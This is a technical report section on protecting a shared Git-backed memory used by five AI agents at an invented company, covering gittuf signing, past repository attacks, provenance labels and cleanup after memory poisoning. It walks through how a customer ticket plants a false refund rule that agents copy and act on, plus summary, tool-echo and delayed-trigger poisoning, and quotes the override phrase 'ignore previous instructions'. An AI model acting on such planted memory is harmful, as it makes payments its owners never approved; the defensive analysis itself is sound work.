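If the invented company merged its 200 daily entries one at a time, it would reach 1,000 pushes in five days. At the slowest rate in the table, a client with no saved results would then need almost seven minutes to check them all. The company's policy would have only about a dozen keys, so its checks should be faster, but it still shouldn't repeat all of them in a fresh clone for every session. gittuf can cache its results between checks, a feature that left developer mode in version 0.11.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gittuf*. The company should keep this cache where no agent can edit it.

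Yelgundhalli and colleagues also examined seven past attacks on source code repositories and concluded that gittuf would have protected against all of them. They based this conclusion on gittuf's design and did not re-enact the attacks.

### Three incidents and what failed in each

In March 2021, two malicious commits appeared in the source code of the programming language PHP under the names of two of its developers. The project's server checked SSH keys, but Popov (2021), one of those developers, later explained that it also accepted pushes over HTTPS with a password. Those pushes bypassed the software that normally controlled access.

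The NDSS paper attributes the PHP attack to a compromised server, as PHP's maintainers did at first. They later withdrew that explanation and said their user account database might have leaked. gittuf would still have helped, because someone with only a stolen password can't sign a valid log entry.

In 2018, an attacker obtained the password of an administrator of the GitHub organisation for Gentoo, a version of Linux. The attacker removed the developers' access and pushed commits meant to delete users' files. The malicious versions stayed up for hours. Branch rules could not have contained the attack, because the stolen account could change them. With gittuf, the developers would have been able to detect the unauthorised commits using their own copies of the repositories, but they would still have needed GitHub's help to regain access.

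In 2025, an attacker used a leaked token to move almost every version tag of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that about 23,000 repositories used in their automated jobs. Jobs that requested a version by one of the moved tags then ran code that printed their secrets into build logs. The old commits had not changed, only the tags that pointed to them. The write gateway runs in the same kind of automated job, so the company should specify each outside component by its full commit ID.

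### What gittuf leaves open

Yelgundhalli and colleagues exclude freeze attacks because developers talk by email and chat, so someone would soon notice a missing change. The company's agents don't have this safeguard, since nobody tells the finance agent when a colleague corrects the refund rule. The expiry time on the index doesn't help either, because the builder would keep publishing new indexes from the old commit.

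The 2016 design addressed stale data by making each client write a random number to the store when it fetched. The next log entry had to include that number. If the host later revealed an entry it had hidden, the missing number would expose the delay. But this requires a write for every read, which doesn't suit agents with read-only credentials. In the company's setup, the gateway makes every push, so it can send the newest log entry's number to the builder over the company's own network. The builder should raise an alarm if the newest entry the forge presents is older than that.

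Merging on the forge's website creates another gap. When someone clicks GitHub's merge button, GitHub moves `main`, but no authorised person signs a log entry. gittuf can record approvals given on GitHub, but those records don't cover the merge itself. Yelgundhalli and colleagues acknowledge that any push made without gittuf leaves the branch open to manipulation until a gittuf user next pushes to it. That user may then unknowingly vouch for whatever the host added in the meantime. The second key holder should therefore merge with gittuf rather than on the website.

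A fresh clone also needs trusted copies of the owners' keys. If nobody supplies them, gittuf trusts the keys it finds on first contact, and a compromised host could supply its own. The company should install the owners' keys on the builder's machine by hand. It should also review its existing entries before it starts using gittuf, because gittuf treats everything already in the repository as verified.

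gittuf is still maturing. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* announced the project's promotion to the foundation's incubating stage, while the NDSS paper still describes it as a sandbox project. The release notes for the first beta, version 0.10.0, warn that "some sharp edges remain". According to its May 2025 design document, gittuf didn't yet check new log entries automatically when it fetched them, so the builder should run `gittuf verify-ref main` itself before each build.

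In May 2026, the gittuf project disclosed that the forge, or anyone who could push to the log, could reinstate an older gittuf policy by adding a log entry (GitHub, *gittuf's policy can be rolled back to prior valid versions*, 2026). The older policy only had to carry enough signatures from the current owners. If the company had once let a single person change `main`, an attacker could have restored that rule.

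Version 0.14.0 fixes this with a number that must rise by one each time a policy file changes. Everyone who checks the repository has to upgrade, and an owner has to run a command that adds the number to existing files. NIST's *CVE-2026-44544 Detail* lists the flaw as medium severity. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-44544* marks the package in Ubuntu 26.04 as "Needs evaluation", so users of that package should check their version.

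### A policy for the five agents

In plain words, the company's policy could be:

| What changes | Who must sign |
|---|---|
| `memory/support` | The support agent's key, with a matching rule for each of the other four agents |
| `main` | Two of three people: the finance lead, the sales lead and the operations lead |
| `vendors/`, on any branch | The finance lead |
| `AGENTS.md` and `skills/`, on any branch | A platform administrator, with a key used for nothing else |
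| Any other branch or tag | Two of the three people who control `main` |
| The policy itself | Two of three owners, with keys kept offline |

The row for other branches and tags is necessary because gittuf accepts any key for a name that no rule covers. The company should test how this row overlaps with the others, to make sure it doesn't block the agents' own branches or allow a second way to move `main`.

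The agents keep their read-only accounts. A signing service signs the log entry for an agent's own branch, and the gateway pushes it. If a compromised support agent writes the false rule to `vendors/refunds.md` on that branch, the check fails because the finance lead didn't sign the commit. If it writes the rule under `support/` instead, the rule still needs two people before it reaches `main`.

Suppose an attacker steals an administrator's GitHub account, switches off the branch rules and pushes the false rule directly to `main`. The attacker has none of the three keys, so the log contains no valid entry for the change. The builder rejects the commit, and agents keep using the last valid index until it expires. The attack would succeed if the attacker stole two keys or persuaded two of the three people to approve the rule.

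Approving entries one at a time doesn't work well, because each approval names the current commit on `main` and every merge therefore invalidates the approvals still waiting. With 200 entries a day, reviewers would spend much of their time signing again. The company could instead combine accepted entries into one merge before each index build, every four hours, which would need 12 signatures a day. Entries already wait for the next build, so combining them need not delay them much in reaching the agents.

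### When a small team can trust its forge

For many small teams, gittuf would add work but little protection. If the same two people administer the forge and would hold all the keys on the laptops they use to administer it, an attacker who takes over those laptops gets both the keys and control of the forge. A team can also reasonably trust a large commercial forge if a false entry could cause only mistakes that people would notice and undo, such as a badly formatted report.

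Such a team should still protect its administrators' accounts with hardware security keys and keep a second copy of the repository somewhere those accounts can't access. A short script can check every hour that `main` still descends from the last commit it recorded, which would detect a rollback but not a newly added false rule.

The invented company is in a different position because its finance agent can make payments based on one sentence. It should either use gittuf for `main` or have the payment program check refund rules against a finance system that the forge's administrators can't edit. The second option is simpler if payments are the only serious risk.

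## Recording origins and removing poison after it is found

gittuf can prove that two authorised people approved the false refund rule, but not that the rule began as a customer's claim. Git's author field and signatures don't record that either. Provenance fills this gap by recording an entry's sources as well as its writer. With that record, the company can stop an outsider's claim from authorising a payment. If the claim turns out to be false, the company can also find every entry that repeats it.

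### Attaching a label and keeping it

For the false rule, the provenance record might look like this:

```
entry:    support/vendor-17-refunds.md
sha256:   5be1...
writer:   support agent, session 3021
sources:  ticket 4817
label:    outside
use:      answers only
```

The hash ties the record to one exact text. The label shows that some of the content came from outside the company, and the last line limits how agents may use the entry. The finance agent can use the entry to answer "What did the customer claim?" but not to skip an approval.

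The software around the model should list the sources, not the agent. A compromised agent could leave out the ticket, and an uncompromised one can make mistakes. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), a paper on keeping permissions intact when an agent condenses its context, cites research in which agents saved permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attacker. The software can write a more reliable list because it handles every ticket, web page and memory entry that the model reads. The write gateway then stores the record in a folder that agents can't change.

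Recording where a memory came from is harder when agents search their memory with shell commands, since one command may open hundreds of files. The company can make agents read memory through a search service that logs each result, or it can count every file the session opened as a source.

When an agent summarises several entries or a merge combines two, the result inherits all their sources and the least trusted of their labels. Git merges text line by line and does not check labels, so it could put an outsider's sentence under a header marked "trusted". The gateway therefore has to recompute the label after each merge.

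The drawback is that too many entries get the outside label. If a support session reads one ticket and writes ten entries, all ten get the label, including a billing address it copied from the vendor register. Someone then has to check the address against the register before it can be used for a payment.

### How MemLineage follows influence

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to reduce this cost by estimating how much each source influenced a new entry. Their system signs every entry and links it to its parents, meaning the entries in the model's context when the model wrote it. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. A new entry $c$ with parents $P_c$ gets this label:

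$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The entry takes the worst label among the parents whose influence exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. A second model can instead score each parent's influence, or the system can measure the writing model's attention to each parent, which requires access to that model's internals.

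Before a payment or other sensitive action, a gate checks the labels of the memories that supplied the action's details. It can refuse the action, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. If a trusted record contains the right payee, the gate can also swap it in for the attacker's.

In scripted tests without a live model, MemLineage stopped all three attacks, while signatures alone stopped only the one whose entries came from an unregistered key. Ouyang and Hou also tested a live agent that summarised an outsider's document in one session and read the summary in another. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage, it did so in none of 20, though a true rate of up to 16% can't be ruled out from so few trials.

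Blocking an attack can leave the user's task unfinished. In six banking tests, the researchers made the agent trust whatever its tools returned. Without MemLineage, the attacker succeeded in all six, whether or not signatures were used. With MemLineage, the attacker succeeded in none. When the gate only refused the payment, the agent completed the user's task in two of the six tests. When the gate replaced the attacker's details with those from a trusted bill, the agent completed the task in four.

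Because of the threshold, the label can disappear after several rewrites. Suppose the second model gives the first rewrite a weight of 0.9 and each later one 30% less than the one before. The fifth weight is $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, so at $\tau = 0.3$ that link no longer counts. If no other link counts either, MemLineage marks the entry as trusted, the best label available.

An attacker can try to cause the same failure by hiding an entry's parent or by surrounding the false text with trusted entries that seem more influential. Ouyang and Hou report these weaknesses and offer stricter settings. One setting blocks any sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded parent, but it also blocks a legitimate reminder that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again. For the refund rule, the company should give every source a weight of 1, because a missing label can let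 a false refund through, whereas an unnecessary one delays a refund.

### Origin-bound authority

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a defence shouldn't rely on an entry's wording or its recorded links, because an attacker can change both. The paper examines three ways to hide an outside origin:

- **Summary:** The support agent rewrites the customer's claim as its own note.
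- **Tool echo:** A trusted tool receives the claim and returns it, so the claim appears to come from the tool.
- **False agreement:** The attacker submits several tickets with the same claim, and the resulting entries seem to confirm each other.

Louck's design sets an entry's authority when it enters memory, based on the channel it came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool may support an action. An agent's own note may only provide information, and outside content may not support any action. Text that an agent derives from outside content keeps the outside label even if the agent rewords it. The output of a tool call takes the least trusted label among its inputs.

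Before a consequential action, a gate examines the value that matters most, such as the payee. It allows the action if any of these conditions holds:

1. The value doesn't come from outside content in memory.
2. At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value.
3. The user has approved this exact action with a single-use authorisation that names the tool, the value and the amount.

Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, different administrators and no shared data supplier. Repeating a claim in ten tickets therefore adds no authority to it.

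The company would have to adapt this gate, because the false rule doesn't change the payee or the amount. The vendor register and the order system could correctly confirm both, and the refund would still go out without the required approval. The payment request therefore needs a field for the reason no approval is necessary, and the gate has to check that field too.

#### What the proofs cover

Louck used TLA+, a language that lets a program check every state a system can reach, to model how an agent writes memories, retrieves them and acts on them. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and required two confirming sources. When the gate relied on wording or links, the checker found a successful attack in which an agent saved outside text, paraphrased it and acted on it. It also found a violation when the system didn't record origins at the time of writing. With Louck's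 rule, it found no violations in the 3,270 reachable states.

The checker then confirmed that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions, but this broader claim does not yet have a fully machine-checked proof.

The proofs assume that the monitoring software labels every origin correctly and that the attacker can't forge a label. In the model, a paraphrase changes an entry's text and links but never its origin. The proofs therefore show that correct labels are sufficient, but not that real software can always keep them correct. For example, suppose the company counts the help-desk system as a trusted tool and the finance agent looks up a vendor in it. The lookup sends only a vendor number, but the answer may include the customer's false claim. The company should treat any system that stores outsiders'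 text as an outside source.

#### What the tests found

Louck tested several kinds of defence with eight models from six companies. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Attacks that hid their origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded links | 0% | 47% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

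Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that had enough confirmation. Louck's design sent the unconfirmed ones to the user. In a related test, Louck's design still stopped every attack without the two-source option, but the agents completed 77% of their legitimate tasks, compared with 96% when the option was available.

The main test gave the gate correct origin labels, so the zeros follow from the rule. A more realistic test used Mem0, which rewrites entries when it saves them. The attack succeeded in half of the 96 undefended trials and in none of the 96 with Louck's design. In another test, attackers who controlled one trusted source failed, but those who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time.

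The gate controls actions but not answers, so the sales agent could still repeat the false rule to a customer. Louck also leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. In the company's store, one gateway would have to assign the labels for all five agents, so that the support agent's note is still labeled as outside content when it reaches finance.

A correct origin doesn't guarantee that an instruction is current either. Suppose the finance lead writes "Waive approval for Vendor 17" and later "Cancel that". If a summary keeps only the first message, its source is genuine, but an agent reading it would wrongly conclude that the waiver still applies. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* addresses this by requiring the program that authorises an action to receive all of the user's messages from the session, in order.

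### How well the criticism of MemLineage holds up

Louck objects that an attacker can break an entry's links in MemLineage, after which the system trusts the entry. This is a fair criticism of MemLineage's default settings when a second model scores the links, and Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk. However, Louck tested a simplified stand-in rather than MemLineage itself. In the summary attack, the stand-in loses the link to the outside source, but MemLineage's simplest setting should keep that link because it connects each new entry to everything the agent has just retrieved.

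The objection about tools is stronger. Louck also tested a stricter stand-in that refuses an action when an entry's origin is unclear. The success rate of summary attacks fell from 78% to 0%, but tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time. MemLineage's formula passes labels from one memory entry to another but doesn't cover what happens inside a tool call.

Louck also writes that MemLineage provides no way for legitimate outside information to support an action. Louck overlooks MemLineage's options to prompt the user or take the correct value from a trusted record.

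Both designs need a complete record of what the model read before it wrote. If the ticket is missing from the log, neither design can identify the false rule as outside content.

### Why poison may surface late

Labels won't catch everything, and a poisoned entry may do nothing until a particular task triggers it. A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory, including gradual changes in behaviour, hidden triggers, rewritten policies and chains of poisoned entries. Stuff, a technology news site, republished their account from The Conversation.

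Gradual changes and hidden triggers could pass tests that examined one step at a time, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks looked less suspicious for a while before they succeeded. A week without visible problems after a suspicious ticket is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean. The article doesn't report success rates or name the models, so readers can't tell from it how common such delays are.

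In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), several attacks remained highly effective after five harmless, intervening question-answering tasks, and effectiveness did not generally decline across the agents and scenarios. *MemPoison* identifies another reason for late discovery. Some records look harmless when an agent saves them and cause damage only when it retrieves them together. For example, one entry might say that Vendor 17 belongs to a certain group, and another that the group's refunds need no approval.

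### The refund rule in six commits

Suppose a reviewer mistakenly approves the false rule and the company discovers it later. Each agent signs its own commits, and the company merges them unchanged. The sixth commit is the company's first attempt at a repair.

| Commit | Signer | Change | Sources | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Support agent | "Vendor 17 refunds need no approval" | Ticket 4817 | Outside |
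| C2 | Purchasing agent | Vendor 17's new billing address | Vendor register | Trusted |
| C3 | Sales agent | Profile of Vendor 17 with the new address and "refunds can go out at once" | C1, C2 | Outside |
| C4 | Operations agent | The warehouse's holiday hours | Site calendar | Trusted |
| C5 | Support agent | "Vendor 17's accountant prefers email" | Ticket 4817 | Outside |
| C6 | Finance lead | Revert of C1 | | |

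C6 deletes the support agent's file without a conflict, because no later commit changed it. But the claim is still in the sales agent's profile, which is in another file. The next time the finance agent looks up refunds for Vendor 17, it finds the profile and can skip the approval again.

The usual Git searches miss this copy. A list of the support agent's commits contains C1 and C5 but not C3. A search for "approval" doesn't find the profile either, because the sales agent used different words. The signature on C3 is valid and correctly identifies the sales agent, which never saw the ticket.

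The provenance records link C1 directly to C3, which lists C1 as a source. They also link the ticket to C5, which may be true but needs checking. The finance lead then removes the sentence about refunds from the profile and keeps the address. If the finance lead writes the corrected profile from the vendor register alone, the profile can have a trusted label. If an agent rewrites it after reading C3, the profile must keep the outside label.

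### The recovery procedure

The company should preserve its logs, then work through these steps:

1. **Freeze promotion.** Stop all merges into the trusted branches and any background job that summarises memory, because it could copy the false rule during the clean-up. Hide the rule through the index's block list and require a person to approve every refund to the vendor.
2. **Revoke the agent's access.** Disable its credentials and stop its sessions, including any helper agents it started. *Always-On Agents* describes a protocol in which a helper's authority expires soon after its parent agent stops running. Without such a limit, the company has to stop each helper separately.
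3. **Find its commits.** The command `git log --format='%h %GF %s'` lists each commit with the fingerprint of its signing key. If someone stole the credentials, everything the agent wrote since the theft is suspect. If one ticket misled the agent, start with the entries that list that ticket.
4. **Follow the provenance.** Find every entry that lists a bad entry as a source, then every entry that lists one of those, until no new ones appear.
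5. **Remove the false content.** Delete false entries and correct those that are partly true, on every branch.
6. **Rebuild the indexes** from the corrected commit.
7. **Clear the copies.** Delete saved search results and affected private notes, and restart sessions that have already read the rule.
8. **Check past actions.** Use the retrieval logs to list the sessions that received any affected entry, then examine their payments, messages and changes to settings.

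The search in step 4 has to include edits to old entries, because an entry from before the attack can be poisoned too. When Yang and colleagues tracked how poison spreads, they counted both new entries and harmless ones that an agent had rewritten to contain it.

The company has to ask for any wrongly paid refund back. It should also correct any email in which an agent repeated the rule. Otherwise, the customer could quote that email in a new ticket as the company's own statement, and the support agent might save the rule again.

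#### When the origin records are missing

Older entries may have no record of their origin. *MemAudit* (2026) presents a method for finding which stored memories caused an agent's harmful action. One way to do this is to repeat the session without one memory and see whether the agent still takes the action. The drawback, as *DriftGuard* (2026) points out, is that a session with eight retrieved memories needs eight replays. The company would have to run them with a fake payment system.

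Testing entries by removing one at a time can also miss a false rule that is stored twice. If the finance agent retrieved both C1 and C3, it still pays when either one is removed, so neither appears to be the cause. The company should also test removing groups of entries together, such as everything about Vendor 17.

Before it reopens promotion, the company should ask the finance agent to process a test refund for the vendor, and repeat the test after several ordinary tasks, because a single test can miss some attacks that appear late.

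### Reverting, purging and restoring

After `git revert C1`, the old commit stays in the history with its signature, so investigators can still examine it. An agent with a full clone could also find the rule by searching old commits. The company can prevent this by giving agents only the current files, without the `.git` folder.

A revert undoes everything in a commit. If a session saved ten entries in one commit, reverting it removes nine good entries along with the bad one. If the company combines 200 daily entries into six merges, reverting one merge removes about 33 entries. A better fix is a new commit that deletes only the false file or sentence.

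The rule can also return from a less trusted branch. During promotion, the gateway copied the text into a new commit on `main`, so Git has no record linking that copy to the original on the support agent's branch. If the company deletes the rule only from `main` and later merges the support branch, Git can treat the original file as a new addition and restore it without a conflict. Step 5 therefore covers every branch.

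Purging removes the content from history as well. A tool such as `git filter-repo` rewrites every commit from C1 onwards, so it breaks signatures just as `git history drop` does. Purging also requires a force push, which the rules on `main` forbid, and the index builder would reject the rewritten history. Existing clones still contain the old commits, and anyone who merges and pushes from one can bring them back. The forge may also keep copies in closed pull requests.

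A purge is worth this trouble when the company must erase personal data. It can also remove a leaked password, though the company has to change the password anyway. Purging the false refund rule adds little protection and destroys evidence.

MemLineage keeps the original entry after a deletion and adds a signed marker with the entry's ID and the reason for removing it. The company could keep a similar list of removed entries and their sources where agents can't read it. The gateway could then send any new proposal based on ticket 4817 to a person.

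Restoring an old snapshot is quick but loses good entries. If the company approved all 200 daily proposals and found the rule after ten days, a snapshot from just before the attack would lack 2,000 entries. If only C1 and C3 were false, restoring it would delete 1,998 good entries. It would also bring back any other false entries the company had removed during those ten days.

Restoring a snapshot makes more sense if an attacker with administrator access changed so many files that nobody can quickly separate the good entries from the bad. The company should then save the commits made after the snapshot on a branch that no agent reads, and return entries to `main` only after review.

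## What each control stops, and what the combination costs

Cleaning up after one false refund rule can take days, so the company needs to know which controls would have stopped which attack, and what drawbacks they have when nobody is attacking. The table shows how the eight controls apply to five cases. In the stolen agent key case, an attacker has copied the key or login that one agent uses to sign and submit entries. In the slow drift case, many small edits, each acceptable alone, turn a correct rule into a false one.

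"Limits" means that a control restricts how much false content gets in, which agents receive it, or what they can do with it. The marks are judgements based on how each control works, because no experiment has compared all eight.

| Control | Hostile text saved by an honest agent | Stolen agent key | Careless or dishonest supervisor | Compromised host | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Helps trace | Helps trace | Helps trace | Limits | Helps trace |
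| Write gateway | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Protected `main` | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| Branches by trust | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| Review before merging | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| Read-only index | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | No effect |
| Outside log | No effect | Limits | Limits | Prevents | No effect |
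| Provenance, checked before payments | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Helps trace |

The only "Prevents" is there because a compromised host lacks the two keys needed to add a rule to `main`. The host can still withhold new entries. Protected `main` has no effect in this column because the host can switch off the branch rules.

Signatures made with a stolen key are valid, so signing only helps trace the key. Provenance helps more, because a thief who submits entries from another machine has no session log of what the model read, and the gateway can therefore label those entries as outside content.

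Review doesn't stop a bad supervisor, because the supervisor is the reviewer. The company needs a second person, and it can require one through owner approval on `main` or through the outside log. Provenance limits the harm a careless supervisor can do, because approving a note doesn't remove its outside label. A dishonest supervisor might change the label too.

Drift, in which small edits add up to a large change, is the hardest case. Suppose refunds above 100 euros need a second signature, and an edit each week raises the limit by 10%. After 12 edits the limit is about 314 euros, though no reviewer saw a large change. The gateway's daily allowance is far too high to prevent this. Each month, the company could use one Git command to compare every payment rule with its version from three months earlier.

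The attacker may not need to edit the rule. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes an attacker who contributes a limited number of misleading experiences, which the agent itself condenses into a reusable procedure. The benchmark *MemForm* (2026) includes attacks that change only which experiences an agent keeps or how it merges them. Every source in the provenance record could then be genuine.

### What four defences cost in harmless use

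Most studies of memory defences report how many attacks get through. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what four defences cost when there is no attack:

- Sanitization blocks any message that matches one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- Provenance checking blocks messages that didn't come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks a model whether each message looks suspicious before the agent saves anything from it.
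- The reranker works later, when the agent retrieves memories. A model judges each of the ten best matches and drops those it distrusts, without seeing the question or the original message.

The test agent read a conversation one message at a time, saved memories in Mem0, and then answered questions about it. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as did the two defences that need a model. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. Bhowmik used the first 150 messages of five conversations from LoCoMo, a public set of long dialogues, and ran every set-up three times. The agent was supposed to decline 55 of the 255 questions because the conversation didn't contain an answer.

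| Defence | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | +0.7 | 0% | 0 of 2,250 messages |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | 0% | 0 of 2,250 messages |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 messages |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 9 messages and 101 memories |

No defence measurably reduced accuracy on either kind of question. The 4.7-point gain is probably not a benefit, because blocking one message changes what the agent saves afterwards, and the score on a single conversation varied by up to 9 points even with nothing blocked.

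The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, a drawback that the accuracy figure doesn't show. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only 2 should have been withheld. Another 26 were relevant to the question, though the answer changed from right to wrong in only 3 of those cases. For the finance agent, the missing memory could be the correct refund rule.

An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point drop to the reranker. Bhowmik then found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different answering model than the baseline.

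These results come from one model and one agent with a private memory, and the test could easily miss a loss of one or two points. False alarms can do far more harm in other settings. Bhowmik cites AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, where a detector cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69% to 41.5%.

Three of the four defences resemble parts of the Git setup. Sanitization is like the gateway's fixed text checks, anomaly detection is like the model that screens the review queue, and provenance checking is like a rule about allowed sources. The test couldn't measure the downside of provenance checking, because LoCoMo doesn't record origins and the check could never fire. The fourth defence, the reranker, has no Git counterpart. Nothing in the study resembles signing, protected branches, branch separation, human review, a read-only index or an outside log. The 4.5% therefore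 doesn't measure the downside of the Git controls, which is mostly staff time and delay.

### The nearest tests of the Git controls

No published study appears to have tested commit signing, branch separation or pull-request review on a memory shared by several agents. The closest studies test related ideas in other kinds of store.

*SMSR* tests a form of signing in which a server uses a secret key to add a tag to each memory. Nobody without the key can compute a valid tag, and the agent ignores memories that lack one. In 15 invented business scenarios, this cut the success rate of malicious entries written straight into the database from 93–100% to zero. The agent still answered 90% of ordinary questions usefully. Replacing the key invalidates every older memory, whereas a company can keep checking old Git signatures with the old public key.

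The tag can't stop someone who is allowed to write. For that case, SMSR takes the 20 best matches, answers the question five times from a random five of them, and follows the majority verdict. If one of the 20 is poisoned, each answer has a 1 in 4 chance of including it. The chance that it reaches at least three of the five answers is:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^i \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%$$

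The attack succeeded 8% of the time in the test. With both parts switched on, usefulness was 85%, and every question needed five answers.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested signing alone against an attacker who controls an authorised writer. The attacker planted notes claiming that a safety step, such as confirming a purchase, was already complete. With signing, politely worded notes made the agent skip the step in 99% of trials on GPT-4o and 44% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 100% and 44% with no defence. This agrees with the first column of the table, where signatures only help trace the false refund rule.

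*GateMem* (2026) is the closest work to branch separation. It tests whether agents with a shared memory respect limits on who may read what and whether they forget deleted entries, but it doesn't test poisoning.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing review, though without human reviewers. It compared eight rules for admitting claims to a store shared by a team of six agents. The rule that best kept out falsehoods while still leaving the store useful admitted a claim only if a recent, authoritative source supported it and nothing contradicted it. Across four model families, this rule let in 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones.

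That rule relied on the source's label. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register document, an agent reading the store repeated the claim 70% of the time. When the store held a false claim without a true one beside it, the agent stated the false claim as fact in 97% to 99% of tests. The agent had no other source, so these figures overstate the risk for an agent that can also check a finance system.

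### Three arrangements for the five agents

The company could let every agent push to one branch, as it did at first. It could instead give each agent its own branch and let a program promote entries that pass automatic checks. In the strictest arrangement, a person reads every entry, agents get entries from a read-only index, and the company keeps an outside log. All figures in the table are estimates for the invented company.

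| | Direct writes | Automatic promotion | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a new session can use a lesson | Seconds | 15 minutes | Up to 28.25 hours |
| Routine staff time a day | None | 40 minutes | 7 hours 40 minutes |
| False entries one compromised agent can add to trusted memory in a day | No fixed limit, in any file | 3 to 56, in its allowed folders | 12, in its allowed folders |
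| Recovery after ten days | Check all 2,000 entries, about 67 hours | Check the agent's 400 entries and their copies, 13 hours or more | Hide the known rule within 30 minutes, then check the same 400 entries and their copies |

Staff time for automatic promotion covers a daily sample of 20 entries. For human review, it covers 200 entries at two minutes each and 12 log signatures at five minutes each. Recovery from direct writes takes longest because that arrangement has no signatures or provenance to narrow the search. The figures exclude the work of building the system.

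The third row assumes that the gateway allows an agent 60 files a day, each with one entry, and that all the entries are false. A screener that catches 95% of false entries lets 3 through, and one that catches 6%, as PromptArmor did with polite text, lets 56 through. A person who catches 80% lets 12 through. A person who had rejected 48 false entries from one agent would stop that agent, while the weaker screener would raise only about four alarms. An attacker who submitted one false entry at a time would avoid attention under any arrangement.

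Versions of the second arrangement already exist. In *GitSwarm* (2026), agents work on one problem through a shared Git repository, and the surrounding software isolates, validates and publishes their work. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a shared memory that some teams use at SAP, a business software company. When a coding agent changes its notes, the software asks the developer for permission to contribute the change. Automatic steps then rewrite the change as a question and answer, scan it for security problems and compare it with existing memories.

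By 22 July 2026, SAP's system had processed 900 contributions, of which 483 produced at least one memory. The other 417 produced none, mostly because they repeated known lessons, according to preliminary reviews. Dhanyamraju and Raghav warn that a memory that is wrong but doesn't look suspicious can pass and mislead agents until enough users vote it down. They haven't yet reported whether the system improves anyone's work.

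*TLA-Verus* (2026) has a working gatekeeper like the one in the third arrangement, though its agent writes formal proofs instead of memories. The agent, the gatekeeper and the reviewer run under separate accounts, and only the gatekeeper can read the signing key. The agent can push to a development branch, but `main` moves only to a commit with an accepted review. A commit that has ever been rejected can't merge, so the agent can't keep requesting reviews of the same commit until one succeeds. This rule wouldn't stop an agent from rewording a rejected memory entry and submitting it as a new commit.

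### Strict review or automatic promotion

Strict review can keep useful lessons from the agents that need them. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) tested promotion rules on 120 candidate memories that people had labelled. The paper's own rule, GovMem, counts repeated observations only once if they share a source, prompt or tool. It also checks for contrary evidence and sends doubtful cases to a person.

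| Promotion rule | Automatically promoted entries that were unsafe | Candidates sent to a person | Good entries promoted automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | 37% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 38% | 97% |
| Send everything without independent support to a person | 3% | 49% | 88% |
| GovMem | 3% | 69% | 45% |

GovMem would take about 4 hours 40 minutes of the company's day at two minutes per item, and the simpler rule above it would take about 3 hours 20 minutes. The simpler rule seems better because it was almost exactly as safe and promoted nearly twice as many good entries. But the sample is small and comes from the researchers' own project.

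Review can also become a formality. As the workload grew at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. If a supervisor approves 200 entries a day without reading them, the false refund rule gets through just as it would under automatic promotion, and the review still adds a day's delay.

If promotion is automatic, an attacker can keep testing wording against the checks until the checks change. Li and colleagues found that rewording or relabelling a false claim was enough to get it past every practical rule they tested. Agents may also propose little that deserves automatic promotion. Qi and colleagues had two reviewers judge 133 candidates with potentially large effects, taken from the public records of coding agents. After settling their disagreements, the reviewers found none that was safe to promote automatically.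 They had initially agreed on only 58.6% of the labels, mostly because they differed over whether to reject a candidate or examine it further.

A small store of well-checked lessons can still be useful. In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), up to 90 agents built a shared store while practising customer support for a simulated telecom company. An entry became trusted after ten separate endorsements. The largest groups of agents kept only 45 to 64 entries. With those entries, a new agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.80 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.65 without them. GLM-5 already scored 0.96 without the entries and gained almost nothing from them.

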